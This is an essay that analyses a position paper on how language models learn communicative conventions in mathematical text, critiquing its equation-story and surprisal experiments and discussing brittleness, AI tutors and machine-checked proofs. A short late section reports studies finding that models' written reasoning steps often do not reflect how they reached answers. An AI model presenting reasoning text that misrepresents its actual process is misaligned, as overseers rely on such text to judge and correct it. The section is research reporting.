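# Kyle Mahowald and Coauthors on Mathematics as Human Communication in Language Models

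## The claim that mathematical text is written for readers

*Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* is a short position paper by Sasha Boguraev, Ben Lipkin, Leonie Weissweiler and Kyle Mahowald, a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin. They posted a first version online in September 2024 and a second in October, and presented the work as a poster at MATH-AI, the fourth Workshop on Mathematical Reasoning and AI, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2024. They argue that people write mathematics for other people, so equations and proofs reflect what the writer wanted a reader to notice. Language models learn from these communicative choices in the text, and the authors think people who build AI systems should treat that as an advantage.

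A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. This procedure does not guarantee a true answer. A symbolic solver takes expressions in a fixed notation, rather than the original English problem, and applies exact rules of algebra or logic until it finds a solution or stops without one. A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs that a person or a program has written in its own strict language, and accepts a proof as machine-checked only if every step follows from the rules.

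### The case for discarding the wording

Boguraev and colleagues grant that handling mathematics purely as symbols has important advantages. They give the example of the equation 5 + x = 7, the equation 7 − 5 = x, and a story problem about frogs on a log, all of which can be solved by the same subtraction, with the answer 2. On this view, the story and the order of the terms don't matter. "Symbolic treatment" here means reducing each version to its algebraic content and discarding the rest. A good solver should do this, and it has a fault if its answer changes when the frogs become apples.

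Mathematics itself supports the view. A mathematician can replace an expression with an equal one anywhere, and most of algebra depends on this. Once a problem is in symbols, exact rules apply to it and a machine can check each step, whereas errors enter through the wording.

Research on schoolchildren seems to support this. Many schools teach pupils to look for keywords in word problems, such as "in total" or "more" for addition. Schwartz (2023), in *Why Word Problems Are Such a Struggle for Students*, describes a first-grade problem in which some bunnies are on the grass, three more hop over, and then there are five, so the equation is x + 3 = 5. A district mathematics coordinator in Tennessee told her that nine times out of ten children answer eight, because they pick out the two numbers and add them. Sarah Powell, a researcher in special education, and her colleagues tried the keyword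 method on more than 200 problems from two American standardized tests. By Schwartz's account, it led to the right operation less than half the time in single-step problems and less than 10 percent of the time in multistep problems.

Children's work shows the same weakness. In *How Keywords Impact Word-Problem Performance*, Hardy, Douglas and colleagues examined the equations that 112 third graders wrote for four problems containing the word "more". Most of the children wrote correct equations for the two problems in which "more" signaled addition. Fewer did so for the other two, and children who both had difficulty with mathematics and were learning in two languages did worst.

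Hegarty and colleagues (1995), in *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems*, proposed that unsuccessful solvers use "direct translation", going straight from numbers and keywords to a calculation, while successful solvers build a model of the situation in the problem and plan from that. They supported this with two experiments, one tracking where each group looked in the text and the other testing how well each group remembered a problem's meaning and its exact words. Their participants were undergraduates, as van der Schoot, Bakker Arkema and colleagues (2009) point out in *The consistency effect depends on markedness in less successful but not successful problem solvers*, so the result may not apply to children.

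The problems in these studies resemble this one: a bottle of wine costs 7 euros at one shop, which is 2 euros more than at another, so what do four bottles cost at the other shop? A reader who keeps both shops in mind subtracts 2 from 7 and answers 20, while one who goes by the word "more" adds them and answers 36. Van der Schoot and colleagues gave such problems to Dutch children aged 10 to 12 and compared the 20 best solvers with the 20 weakest. When the misleading phrase was "more than", the weaker children looked back at the relevant information longer and more often, and made no more errors than on straightforward problems. When it was "less than", they did not look back more, but made more errors. The researchers concluded that weaker solvers can also build a mental model, but only do so with the simpler phrase, "more than".

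This evidence supports symbolic treatment less than it first appears to. A model of the situation still includes shops and prices, and building one requires a student to read the sentence more closely than someone looking for keywords would. The studies are evidence against shallow reading, but they do not show that the text can be discarded once someone has extracted an equation.

Other work on word problems points the opposite way, since children calculate differently when the story differs. The 2015 review *Word problems* compares two marble problems. In one, Joe has eight marbles and gives five to Tom. In the other, Joe has three, Tom gives him some more, and now he has eight. Subtraction solves both, but the research the review covers found that the structure of the story was the dominant factor in which strategy a child chose. The story about frogs may therefore share its computation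 with 7 − 5 = x and still lead a reader to use a different strategy.

### How children read the equals sign

The equals sign is a harder case than wording, because it is mathematically symmetric: if a = b, then b = a. Kieran's *Concepts Associated with the Equality Symbol* (1981) reviews studies in which children instead treated it as a "do something signal", a phrase she takes from Behr, Erlwanger and Nichols. First and second graders who saw □ = 3 + 4 complained that it was backwards and rewrote it with the box at the end. Children shown 4 + 5 = 3 + 6 commonly objected that the answer should come after the sign: "It's the end, not another problem."

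The habit lasts a long time. In *Does Understanding the Equal Sign Matter?*, Knuth, Stephens and colleagues (2006) asked 177 pupils at a middle school in the American Midwest what the sign means in 3 + 4 = 7. They sorted the replies into "operational" ones, such as "the total", and "relational" ones, such as "the same as".

| Best definition a pupil gave | Grade 6 | Grade 7 | Grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
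| Operational | 53% | 36% | 52% |
| Relational | 32% | 43% | 31% |

The rest gave some other reply or none. Pupils who gave a relational definition were better at solving equations such as 4m + 10 = 70, and the link held after the researchers controlled for scores on standardized mathematics tests. Foster (2022) notes a milder form of the same reading in *The directionality of the equals sign*, where students prefer 2 + 5 = 7 to 7 = 2 + 5 although they may know that both are true.

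One of Kieran's examples shows how such writing can preserve the steps a student took. In the problem, foresters plant 425 trees and a few years later cut the 217 oldest, leaving 1063 in the forest. The task is to find how many trees there were before the planting. A student wrote 1063 + 217 = 1280 − 425. The equation is false, since the left side is 1280 and the right side is 855, but it accurately records that the student first added back the felled trees to get 1280 and then subtracted the planted ones. A symbolic solver would reject the line, while a teacher would see at once that the student understood the problem but misused the equals sign.

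So readers and writers give the equals sign a direction that the algebra lacks. Studies of children mostly treat this habit as a misconception that gets in the way of learning algebra. But Mirin and Dawkins found that professional mathematicians also read equations asymmetrically, so immaturity can't explain all of it.

### The Communicative Math Hypothesis

Boguraev and colleagues generalize from cases like these. Their Communicative Math Hypothesis is that people make mathematics for other people, so its written form reflects conventions and intentions as well as symbolic content.

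The argument is that writers can nearly always state a mathematical fact in several equivalent ways, and they seldom choose among them at random. They may be following a convention, emphasizing something, or preparing the next step. They rely on readers who know the conventions to infer the likely reason for the choice. Text written by people records an enormous number of these choices, so a system that learns from the text as it stands has a chance to learn the pattern in them. Converting every expression to one standard form beforehand removes that pattern.

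Mahowald and coauthors give the example of 3x + 9 and 3(x + 3). The two are equal for every value of x, but a reader might gather different things from them that are not part of what either expression denotes. The form 3x + 9 suits a quantity that starts at 9 and rises by 3 each time x rises by 1, such as a taxi fare with a fixed charge. It is also convenient for adding another expression, such as 2x − 4. The form 3(x + 3) suggests three equal groups, such as three children who each have x marbles and get 3 more. It also makes it easy to see that the expression is a multiple of 3 whenever x is a whole number, and that it is zero at x = −3. Someone who sees a textbook turn 3x + 9 into 3(x + 3) halfway through a calculation will expect the factor x + 3 to cancel with something soon.

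Linguists use the term pragmatics for this kind of inference, in which readers work out what a writer means beyond the literal content. Mahowald and his coauthors borrow from pragmatics the idea that speakers choose their words rationally, and that these choices can be explained and even calculated. The psychologist Herbert Clark described conversation as a joint activity in which speakers shape what they say for a particular audience, and listeners interpret their words assuming they have done so. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman gave the idea a mathematical form in a 2012 paper in *Science*, using a simple reference game.

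Picture a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker has one word with which to pick out one of them, and says "blue". Taken literally, the word leaves the blue square and the blue circle equally likely. But a speaker who meant the circle had a better word available, "circle", which fits only one object. In the model, a word that fits n objects gets a weight of 1/n, and speakers choose words in proportion to their weights. For the blue circle, "circle" has weight 1 and "blue" has weight 1/2, so the speaker says "blue" one time in three. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" both have weight 1/2, so the speaker says "blue" half the time. The listener then reasons backward by Bayes's rule:

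P(object | word) ∝ P(word | object) × P(object)

If the listener had no prior preference for any object, the probability of the blue square is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 3/5. People's bets in such games closely matched the model's predictions once Frank and Goodman accounted for how eye-catching each object was.

The calculation in this game depends on "blue" and "circle" being true of different things. In algebra, 3x + 9 and 3(x + 3) are true of exactly the same things, so counting what each one fits cannot separate them. The choice between them has to be informative about something else, such as the writer's next move or the feature that deserves attention, and a full model would need to put a value on that (the effort a form saves the reader, for instance). Boguraev and colleagues adopt the general idea of rational choice but do not build such a model. Regularities in mathematical text can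 also come from convention rather than intention. If mathematicians write the distributive law as x(y + z) = xy + xz only because their teachers did, the text will still show a strong regularity, but it will be little evidence of what any particular writer had in mind.

Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2023) made an earlier version of this argument at the previous year's MATH-AI workshop. Their paper, *AI for Mathematics*, described what cognitive science could offer people who build mathematical AI, and called mathematics a "group activity" that depends on effective communication. They observed that what people write for one another is the foundation of the data from which language models learn, and that people leave out much of what they think and write down what they believe essential, so readers must infer the rest. A useful mathematical system might therefore have to infer what its data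 leaves out. It should also assume that its users can do the same, because people often do not need every step and may find a very full answer less helpful. Zhang and colleagues treated communication as one theme among several, along with planning, learning from few examples and the limits of human memory. The 2024 paper makes it the whole thesis and adds experiments.

### "Can" and "should"

The title makes two claims that need different kinds of support. The "can" claim, that language models pick up the regularities that human choices leave in mathematical text, is empirical. The authors test it with two experiments, either of which could have come out negative. The first looks at the word problems that a model writes for an equation and its mirror image. The second tests whether models favor the order in which mathematicians usually write equations and proofs.

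The "should" claim is a recommendation that builders preserve and develop this sensitivity, which symbolic treatment would remove. Experiments on what models currently do cannot justify that recommendation by themselves. The children who read □ = 3 + 4 as backwards had also learned a regularity from the arithmetic around them, and their teachers were right to want them to unlearn it. Supporting the recommendation would require showing that the sensitivity helps someone, such as a student or a mathematician reading a proof, and that it does not make the answers worse.

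The authors want communicative sensitivity in addition to correct answers, and they leave room for symbolic tools, including hybrid systems that produce readable reasoning and check it symbolically. In the problem about bunnies on the grass, a tutor, human or machine, must arrive at 2, and both x + 3 = 5 and x = 5 − 3 lead there. The first equation follows the order of events in the story, so a first grader can match each symbol to an event. The second skips the reasoning that the child is supposed to learn. A good teacher would therefore start with the first, though a solver has no reason to prefer either.

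## The two experiments and what they show

### From an equation to a story and back

The first experiment tests whether a model keeps the two sides of an equation in the same order when it turns the equation into a story. Boguraev and colleagues used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They built each equation by setting two random expressions equal. Each expression adds or subtracts a single-digit number and a single-digit multiple of x, in either order. They then swapped the sides to make a second equation, so 2x + 3 = 4 − 5x becomes 4 − 5x = 2x + 3. They call one "forward" and the other "reverse", but the labels are arbitrary because chance decided which side came first.

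One prompt told GPT-4o that it was a helpful middle-school mathematics teacher and asked for a grade-school problem representing the equation. The problem had to be clear and concise, represent every term and end in a question mark. A separate prompt gave the model the problem without the original equation and asked for the single equation it represented, with x as the unknown.

The paper's example starts from the equation 4 + 3x = 9x − 2. In its story, Sally has 4 candies and receives 3 for every sticker she has, while Jimmy has 9 candies for every sticker he has but loses 2. They end up with the same number of candies, and the question is how many stickers each has. In the story for the mirror image, 9x − 2 = 4 + 3x, Alex has nine equal packs of trading cards, gives away 2 cards, and has 4 cards more than three packs. The answer to both problems is x = 1. A reader who writes down the quantities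 in the order they appear gets the equation each story was written for.

The authors ran the procedure on five sets of 200 pairs. On average GPT-4o recovered the original order 52 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 51 to 54 percent. It produced the opposite order 0.2 percent of the time. (They count three such cases in 1,000 samples, which would be 0.3 percent. But 1,000 pairs contain 2,000 equations, and three in 2,000 does round to 0.2.)

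The stories preserve some information about the order of the equations. The gap between 52 and 0.2 is far too large for chance. Every equation was used in both orders, so the two figures would have been about equal if the stories had lost the order or if GPT-4o had always used the same layout.

### What the 52 percent can mean

About 48 percent of the outputs matched neither order, and the authors do not break them down. Some may have kept the sides in place and swapped terms within one of them, as in 3x + 4 = 9x − 2, which would still preserve the direction. Others may have simplified the equation or gotten it wrong. Random equations also make awkward stories, because their solutions can be fractions. The solution of 2x + 3 = 4 − 5x is 1/7, and that of the appendix's other example, 8 − 5x = 2 + 3x, is 3/4. Such answers are hard to fit into a sensible grade-school problem about whole objects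 like stickers. An equation such as 3x + 2 = 3x + 5 has no solution at all, and the procedure, as the authors describe it, does not exclude such cases.

Boguraev and colleagues rightly conclude that the two stories differ in a way that GPT-4o can detect and a symbolic solver would ignore. The evidence is weaker for their claim that the model interprets the equals sign "in a humanlike way". The first prompt asks for a story that represents every term, and the easiest way to write one is to turn each term into a phrase, working from left to right. The second prompt only requires reversing that translation. A short program with a stock of phrases could do both and recover the original order almost every time, without any information about why a writer would put one side first. Its method would be much the same as the direct translation that Hegarty and colleagues attributed to unsuccessful solvers.

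The order of the terms was also random, so there was no intention behind it to recover. A teacher given the same two equations might well write two different stories, so the result is compatible with the Communicative Math Hypothesis. But GPT-4o would produce the same result if it only kept the terms in the order given.

The two printed stories suggest how one might tell these apart. Sally and Jimmy have equal standing, so mentioning Jimmy first would not change the situation. Only the order of mention connects their story to 4 + 3x = 9x − 2 rather than to 9x − 2 = 4 + 3x. In Alex's story, something happens to the nine packs and then a comparison describes the result, so the direction of the equation comes partly from the events. A useful control would keep the events and change the order of mention, as in this invented sentence: "Three packs and 4 loose cards are what Alex has after giving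 away 2 cards from his nine packs." If GPT-4o now put 4 + 3x on the left, it would be following the sentence, and if it still put 9x − 2 there, it would be following the events.

The experiment also uses one model as both writer and reader, so the results may depend on habits specific to that model. Giving the stories to a different model would test that. Justifying the word "humanlike", though, would require teachers to write problems from the same equations, and pupils or teachers to recover equations from GPT-4o's stories. Repeating the whole procedure without the instruction to represent every term would also help, since that instruction may produce much of the effect.

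### How mathematicians react to a reversed equation

The second experiment draws on *Do Mathematicians Interpret Equations Asymmetrically?* (2022), by the mathematics education researchers Alison Mirin and Paul Dawkins. They used a breaching experiment, a method from sociology in which a researcher breaks a supposed rule without warning and watches whether anyone objects. An objection is evidence that the rule exists.

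Mirin's doctoral dissertation, *Sameness of Representation of Mathematical Entities* (2021), gave an earlier and very detailed account of the study. She interviewed nine people who taught or had taught university mathematics, and told them only that she was studying how experts read, write and interpret mathematics. They read short mathematical texts aloud. In most of these she had reversed an equation or a whole chain of equations, and in one proof she had jumbled the steps.

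Participants objected strongly to some of the changes. One text showed that the average rate of change of x² between x and x + h is 2x + h, but started from 2x + h and worked back. Eight of nine participants objected. Seven of eight objected to a reversed proof by induction, which opened with an expression containing 3n(n + 1) and gave no hint of where it came from. One said, "Who is this? I don't know her." Participants said they preferred the usual order because the left side of an equation should hold the topic and the right side should explain it, because simplifying an expression is easier to follow than complicating it, and because a proof should show how its author found it.

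Other changes drew few objections. Two of nine participants objected to the reversed definition of a homomorphism (a function that preserves an operation), and none of four objected to a reversed proof in set theory, a field that three of the four said they did not know well. The lack of objections is weak evidence that participants didn't notice the changes, because some said later that they had noticed a reversal and not bothered to mention it. When Mirin showed participants p = p ⋆ p, which means that combining p with itself gives p, seven of eight explained it starting from the right-hand side, although none complained about the order.

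### Measuring the order a model expects

Boguraev and colleagues took six one-line rules and four longer derivations, each with a short introduction, from this work. They cut each one at its equals signs, put the resulting expressions into every possible order, and measured how well a model could predict each version.

The measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a token. For a text of N tokens w₁, …, w_N that follows an introduction c, the average is:

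average surprisal = −(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | c, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

With logarithms to base 2, a token with a probability of 1/2 under the model has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so among versions of equal length, the one with the lowest average surprisal has the highest overall probability. For the distributive law, the experiment tests whether a model gives x(y + z) = xy + xz a higher probability than xy + xz = x(y + z) after the words "The distributive law tells us that for all numbers x, y, and z".

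The calculation requires a model's probability for every token in a text the researchers supply. Models with public weights make these probabilities available, and the researchers used four small ones: two general models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, and two that their developers had tuned for mathematics, Mathstral 7B and Qwen2-Math 7B. The models preferred the natural order in nine of the ten items. The table lists their results beside the objections from Mirin's interviews, in which a single task covered the three exponent rules.

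| Item | Expressions | Possible orders | Mathematicians who objected to the altered order | Natural order in the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive law | 2 | 2 | 3 of 7 | Preferred by all four |
| Three exponent rules | 2 each | 2 each | 2 of 3 | Preferred by all four |
| Homomorphism | 2 | 2 | 2 of 9 | Preferred by all four |
| Product rule | 2 | 2 | 6 of 9 | No clear preference |
| Induction proof | 4, one printed twice | 60 | 7 of 8 | Preferred by all four |
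| Set-theory proof | 5 | 120 | 0 of 4 | Preferred by all four |
| Identity-element proof | 5 | 120 | 8 of 8 | 98.3rd percentile |
| Difference quotient | 6 | 720 | 8 of 9 | 99.6th percentile |

The experiment's four derivations provide most of its evidence because they have many more possible orders than the one-line rules. A one-line rule has only two, so a model choosing at random would pick the natural one half the time, and would get all five of the successful rules right once in 32 attempts. That result is suggestive, but the four models learned from similar text, so they are not four independent tests. Five expressions have 120 orders and six have 720, so a random choice would almost never pick the natural order. The percentiles mean that about three of the 720 orders scored better than the natural order of the difference quotient, and about two of the 120 did so for the identity-element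 proof.

The shuffled orders also have a weakness as a comparison. Each expression in a derivation repeats much of the one before it, as when (x + h)² − x² becomes x² + 2xh + h² − x², and a model can predict a line more easily when it can copy most of it from the previous line. Shuffling separates these neighbors, so most shuffled versions would score badly even if the model predicted equally well in both directions. Complete reversal is a better test because it keeps neighbors together, but it is only one of the 720 orders. Mirin used it in three of the four derivations. In the induction and set-theory proofs, the natural order beat every alternative, including the reversal, which is the experiment's best evidence that direction affects how well the models predict. For the other two derivations, Boguraev and colleagues report that a few "nearby" orders scored better, but do not list them.

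The introductions may also help. The text before the induction proof states the goal of showing something about (n + 1)³ − (n + 1), the first expression in the natural order. In the identity-element proof, the chain of equations begins with s′, right after a sentence that ends with s′. Some of the mathematicians gave this link as a reason to start there, so a model that uses it may be sensitive to coherence, or it may just be repeating a recent symbol. Testing the same derivations after a neutral introduction would show how much the link contributes.

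Mahowald and coauthors conclude that the models agree with expert mathematicians. They do agree on the direction, but the authors did not check whether the models' preferences were strongest where the mathematicians objected most. The table shows little evidence that they were. Nobody objected to the reversed set-theory proof, yet all four models preferred its natural order, while the three items on which the models did worst drew many objections.

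A paired t-test found no significant difference between the mathematics-tuned and general models (t = 0.606, p = 0.548). The test compared only two models of each kind on ten items, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the preference evidently does not require special training in mathematics.

### The product rule

The one exception is the rule for the derivative of a product of two functions. Textbooks normally write it as (fg)′ = fg′ + f′g, with the expression to calculate on the left and the way to calculate it on the right. The authors found no clear preference for this natural form. They suggest that the notation caused this, because Mirin and Dawkins's participants were surprised to see f and g where they expected f(x) and g(x). When the authors used the longer notation, they did find the preference.

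Boguraev and colleagues' appendix suggests a simpler explanation. Its list of items in natural order gives the rule as fg′ + f′g = (fg)′. This is the reversed version, which Mirin had written to provoke objections, and six of her nine participants did object to its order. Of the other three, one said later that the missing variable had distracted her, and another seemed to have the same concern. If the experiment used the rule as the appendix prints it, it tested for a preference for the wrong order.

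The reworded version of the item supports this. It puts (fg)′ on the left and keeps the short notation without x, and the models clearly preferred it. The missing x therefore cannot explain why the preference appeared in this version but not in the other. Both emoji versions also put the derivative of the product first.

This explanation is probably right, but the appendix can't prove it. The printed line may be a slip that was never in the code, and the rewording changed the introduction as well as the order. Swapped labels should also have produced a clear preference for the usual form, but the authors report only that there was no clear preference for the form they called natural. They don't print the version with f(x) and g(x), so its order is unknown. Scoring both orders of this line again would settle the question, and might well raise the result from nine out of ten to ten.

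The appendix has another error in the difference quotient, where the fifth expression is 2xh/h² but should be (2xh + h²)/h. This error matters less because it appears in every order, but it means the six printed expressions are not all equal.

### What the emoji versions rule out

The distributive law almost certainly appeared in the models' training data, so they might have been reproducing it from memory. Boguraev and colleagues therefore made three more sets of items. One rewords the text, one replaces the variables and some of the names with emojis, and one does both. The preference for the natural order largely held in all three.

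The preference for one order was fragile in places. For the rule bˣ × bʸ = bˣ⁺ʸ, it was no longer clear when only the introduction changed, from "Recall the Properties of Exponents" to "Here are some exponent properties". A few words can apparently change the preference when there are just two orders to choose between.

The emoji versions are good evidence against word-for-word recall, because a model is unlikely to have seen the distributive law written with three emoji faces. But the parentheses, the plus signs and the words "distributive law" remain, and a model could have learned from many copies in ordinary letters that the factored form comes first after those words. That would still be a regularity that symbolic treatment discards, so the result supports the authors' claim that models can learn such regularities. The result doesn't show whether the models have learned anything about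 the reason for the order or only how common it is.

Three of Mirin's participants accepted xy + xz = x(y + z) as an equation but objected to calling it the distributive law, because read from left to right it is a rule for factoring. For them, the right order depended on what the reader was meant to do. To test whether this is also true of the models, an experimenter could put the equation in a lesson on factoring, without naming the rule, and see whether their preferred order changes. A model that had only learned the more common order would probably not switch.

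Neither experiment measures a benefit to a reader. The authors write that the models' agreement with mathematicians leads to systems whose mathematics people can interpret. But surprisal measures how unexpected a model finds a text that someone else wrote, which is weak evidence of how clearly the model itself writes. In the first experiment, the only reader is GPT-4o. The interviews come closer to measuring a benefit, since the mathematicians said that a good order makes each step easier to check. But they were describing preferences, and Mirin did not time them or test whether they understood one version better than the other.

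## Whether sensitivity to wording is a strength or an error

Changing the wording of a problem can change a language model's answer even when the mathematics stays the same. Researchers usually call this brittleness and consider it a defect. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that some of this sensitivity may be useful, because the cues that affect models also mean something to people. For instance, mathematicians often call functions f and g, so a reader who sees f expects a function. Extra details, notation, the phrasing of a question and the order of the facts also influence how people understand a problem. The authors interpret earlier findings about order the same way they interpret their own result on mirror-image equations.

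Many studies of brittleness alter problems from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Sharma, Barman and colleagues (2025) discuss three of them in *DIMSUM*. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that rearranging the premises, the sentences that state a problem's facts, affected models' reasoning. Shi and colleagues (2023) inserted irrelevant information. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in a test called GSM-Symbolic, changed names and numbers and added premises. They found that new names or numbers alone could lower performance.

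### When a change of wording should change the answer

Some rearrangements change what a text means. Sharma and colleagues give this example: "John picked 3 apples. Sam picked 4 apples. He then picked 2 more." Most readers take "he" to be Sam, so Sam picked 6 apples. Swapping the first two sentences makes "he" refer to John, so Sam picked only 4. A model that says Sam picked 6 apples in the first version and 4 in the second has understood both texts. But if the last sentence said "Sam then picked 2 more", the answer would be 6 in either order, and a model that changed its answer would be wrong.

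It is harder to judge whether sensitivity to irrelevant details is a strength or an error. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both got a GSM-Symbolic problem wrong that asks how many kiwis someone picked over three days and mentions that some of Sunday's were smaller. Suppose he picked 40 on Friday, 50 on Saturday and 80 on Sunday, including five small ones. The total is 170, but a solver who subtracts the small ones gets 165.

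People could easily make this mistake too. They expect a writer to mention things for a reason, and school problems seldom include a number that the solution doesn't need, so a reader may suspect that the five small kiwis should be subtracted. But small kiwis still count toward the total, so 165 is wrong. It would be right if the question were how many kiwis he could sell to a shop that refuses small ones. A solver who had dropped the remark about size when turning the story into numbers could not answer that question.

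It is reasonable to call sensitivity to wording a feature when the wording determines which question someone is asking, but a mistake when the question is settled and the wording still changes the answer. Boguraev and colleagues don't draw this line explicitly, though they want systems to remain correct and would presumably count 165 as an error. Their view suggests where the error comes from, and therefore a different remedy, which is to help a model work out what purpose each detail serves in the text instead of removing the text.

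Not every distracting detail has such an explanation. In a problem from Shi and colleagues' collection, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, and her brother's shoe size is 80. Her balance is $76. No reader would expect a shoe size to affect it, so a model that used the 80 could not be following a human convention about relevance. Sharma and colleagues left this collection out of their own tests because many of its added sentences are unrelated to the rest of the story.

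### Whether cues in the text help models solve problems

As a remedy, Sharma and colleagues told models how the parts of a problem fit together. They had a model label the relations between clauses. "Narration" means that one event follows another, "Elaboration" means that a clause adds detail, and "Background" means that a clause gives context the calculation doesn't use. In the kiwi problem, the small size of some kiwis is background to Sunday's picking. When the prompt included these labels, every model they tested solved the problem.

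They then tested four Llama models on the harder GSM8K problems, those with at least four premises, and on three altered versions of each problem. The first moved each story to a new setting, with digital files in place of food and storage sizes in place of weights. The second changed the numbers, and the third replaced words with synonyms. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

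| Version of the problems | Llama 3.1 8B | 8B with labels | Llama 3.1 70B | 70B with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 88.2 | 96.0 | 98.3 |
| New setting | 32.3 | 71.7 | 59.6 | 89.9 |
| New numbers | 73.7 | 77.8 | 94.9 | 97.0 |
| Synonyms | 56.6 | 75.7 | 80.8 | 91.9 |

The 70B model's score fell by about 1 point with new numbers, about 15 with synonyms and about 36 with a new setting. Synonyms should not change the answer, so most of this loss is error. Some of it may come from the altered problems. For example, a kilogram is always 1,000 grams, but a gigabyte can be 1,000 or 1,024 megabytes. With the labels, the model regained most of the points it had lost in the new setting.

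This is good evidence that information about how the parts of a text relate to each other can make answers more accurate, which neither of Boguraev and colleagues' experiments showed. But discourse information alone may not explain the improvement. The 70B model wrote the labels for the smaller models too, so their gains may partly reflect help from a stronger model. The label definitions also refer to the calculation. A background clause is one that the calculation doesn't need, and an elaboration can introduce an intermediate step, so labeling every clause correctly already involves solving part of the problem.

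Newer open models still lose accuracy when problems change. Paul, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-Plus-BN*, tested six of them in Bangla on 1,000 problems and 8,000 variants, some reworded and some with a distracting sentence. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B did best on the original problems, with 96 percent, but larger models such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.3 70B handled the variants better. Paul and colleagues also cite a Bangla study of seven smaller models, in which distracting details lowered the scores of ordinary models by up to 41 points. Models trained for reasoning lost 14 to 20 points but used five times as many tokens.

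These results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians who had dismissed such models as too error-prone began to try them. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question. Models this capable probably don't often fail on problems like the kiwi one, although success on hard problems doesn't prove that wording never affects their answers. Boguraev and colleagues wrote in 2024 that language models without symbolic solvers lacked correctness and robustness. That description no longer fits the best models well, so the case for legible mathematics can't rely on the claim that legible systems are unreliable.

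### Tutors that read students' mistakes

Good teachers choose problems that probe a particular concept, and can often spot a misunderstanding from how a student talks or writes. Boguraev and colleagues recommend that AI tutors learn to do both. Sensitivity to wording is more clearly useful here than in the rest of their advice, because a student's odd notation is often the best evidence of what the student thinks.

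The student who wrote 1063 + 217 = 1280 − 425 in the problem about trees was using the equals sign to mean "and then". The tutor should show the student how to write the two steps separately. More subtraction practice would be a waste of time. The tutor must also say that the equation is false. If it accepted the line because the intention was clear, it would reinforce a habit that makes algebra difficult later.

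The recommendation is plausible, but Boguraev and colleagues did not test a tutor or show students the problems that GPT-4o wrote for the study. Researchers could test it directly by collecting wrong answers with different causes. In the problem about four bottles of wine, one student might answer 36 euros because the word "more" suggested addition. Another might answer 28 because she used the 7-euro price from the wrong shop. Researchers could check whether a tutor identifies each cause from the student's working, and then whether the student solves the next problem.

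### The case for machine-checked proofs

For research, Boguraev and colleagues recommend hybrid systems that combine readable reasoning with symbolic checking. Supporters of machine-checked mathematics could reply that the checking is what matters. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* explains the appeal of this view, though De Toffoli and Duede do not share it. Ordinary proofs contain gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. On the standard explanation, they still establish their conclusions because someone could, in principle, expand them into complete logical arguments. A machine-checked proof supplies that complete argument, with every definition and inference explicit, and a computer can check it without anyone understanding it.

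Machine checking also changes how mathematicians can work together. Hartnett explains in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that they can break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together, confident that each piece is correct. A contributor doesn't have to trust the others or follow their arguments.

The invariant subspace problem shows what can happen without such a check. The question is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts the history. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced in 2013 that the answer was yes, but a gap came to light within days, and they withdrew the paper when they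 could not close it. Per Enflo also argued for yes in 2023, but other mathematicians have not accepted his proof. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample found by its model Claude, with a machine-checked proof, which shows that the answer is no.

### Whether readable steps show how a model reached its answer

Hybrid systems depend on readable reasoning, and many current models already produce a great deal of text that looks like a record of their reasoning before they answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell says that producing this text improves accuracy, but that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model and that much of it can be removed.

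Several experiments support her. When Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work as well as readable steps. Another group found that 30 to 60 percent of the steps in leading open models had minimal effect on the models' answers to mathematics questions. Pavel Izmailov, who works on reasoning models at Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning, a common way to train them, encourages faithful steps.

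Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, and says of the unit distance proof that "the model is reasoning like a human would". But OpenAI has not published the model's raw text for that proof. It released a summary that, as Quanta Magazine points out, two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the text. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true, and why, needs a valid and clear argument. It doesn't matter whether the model found the argument some other way, since human authors also leave out most of their false starts. The experiments are a greater problem for readers who use the steps to learn how the model works or to judge whether its next answer will be reliable. They also complicate the comparison with the mathematicians in Mirin's interviews, some of whom wanted a proof to show how its author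 had found it. A model can write a proof in the natural order, but it may not have found the proof that way.

### Five pages and 17 million lines

The counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, a five-page paper with a Lean proof, is close to the hybrid system that Boguraev and colleagues described. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean proof independently, and three separate checkers accepted it. The five-page paper also explains that its idea came from a construction Claude had read while working on the problem, which was based on an OpenAI result about a related, easier question. Both constructions assemble an operator from blocks. OpenAI's keeps the blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator, while Claude's links copies of the same block through small perturbations. A specialist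 who knows OpenAI's construction can see from this comparison what is new in Claude's, but Lean can accept the proof without the comparison.

An internal research model found the proof on November 14. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed it, and worked with Claude to make the paper readable.

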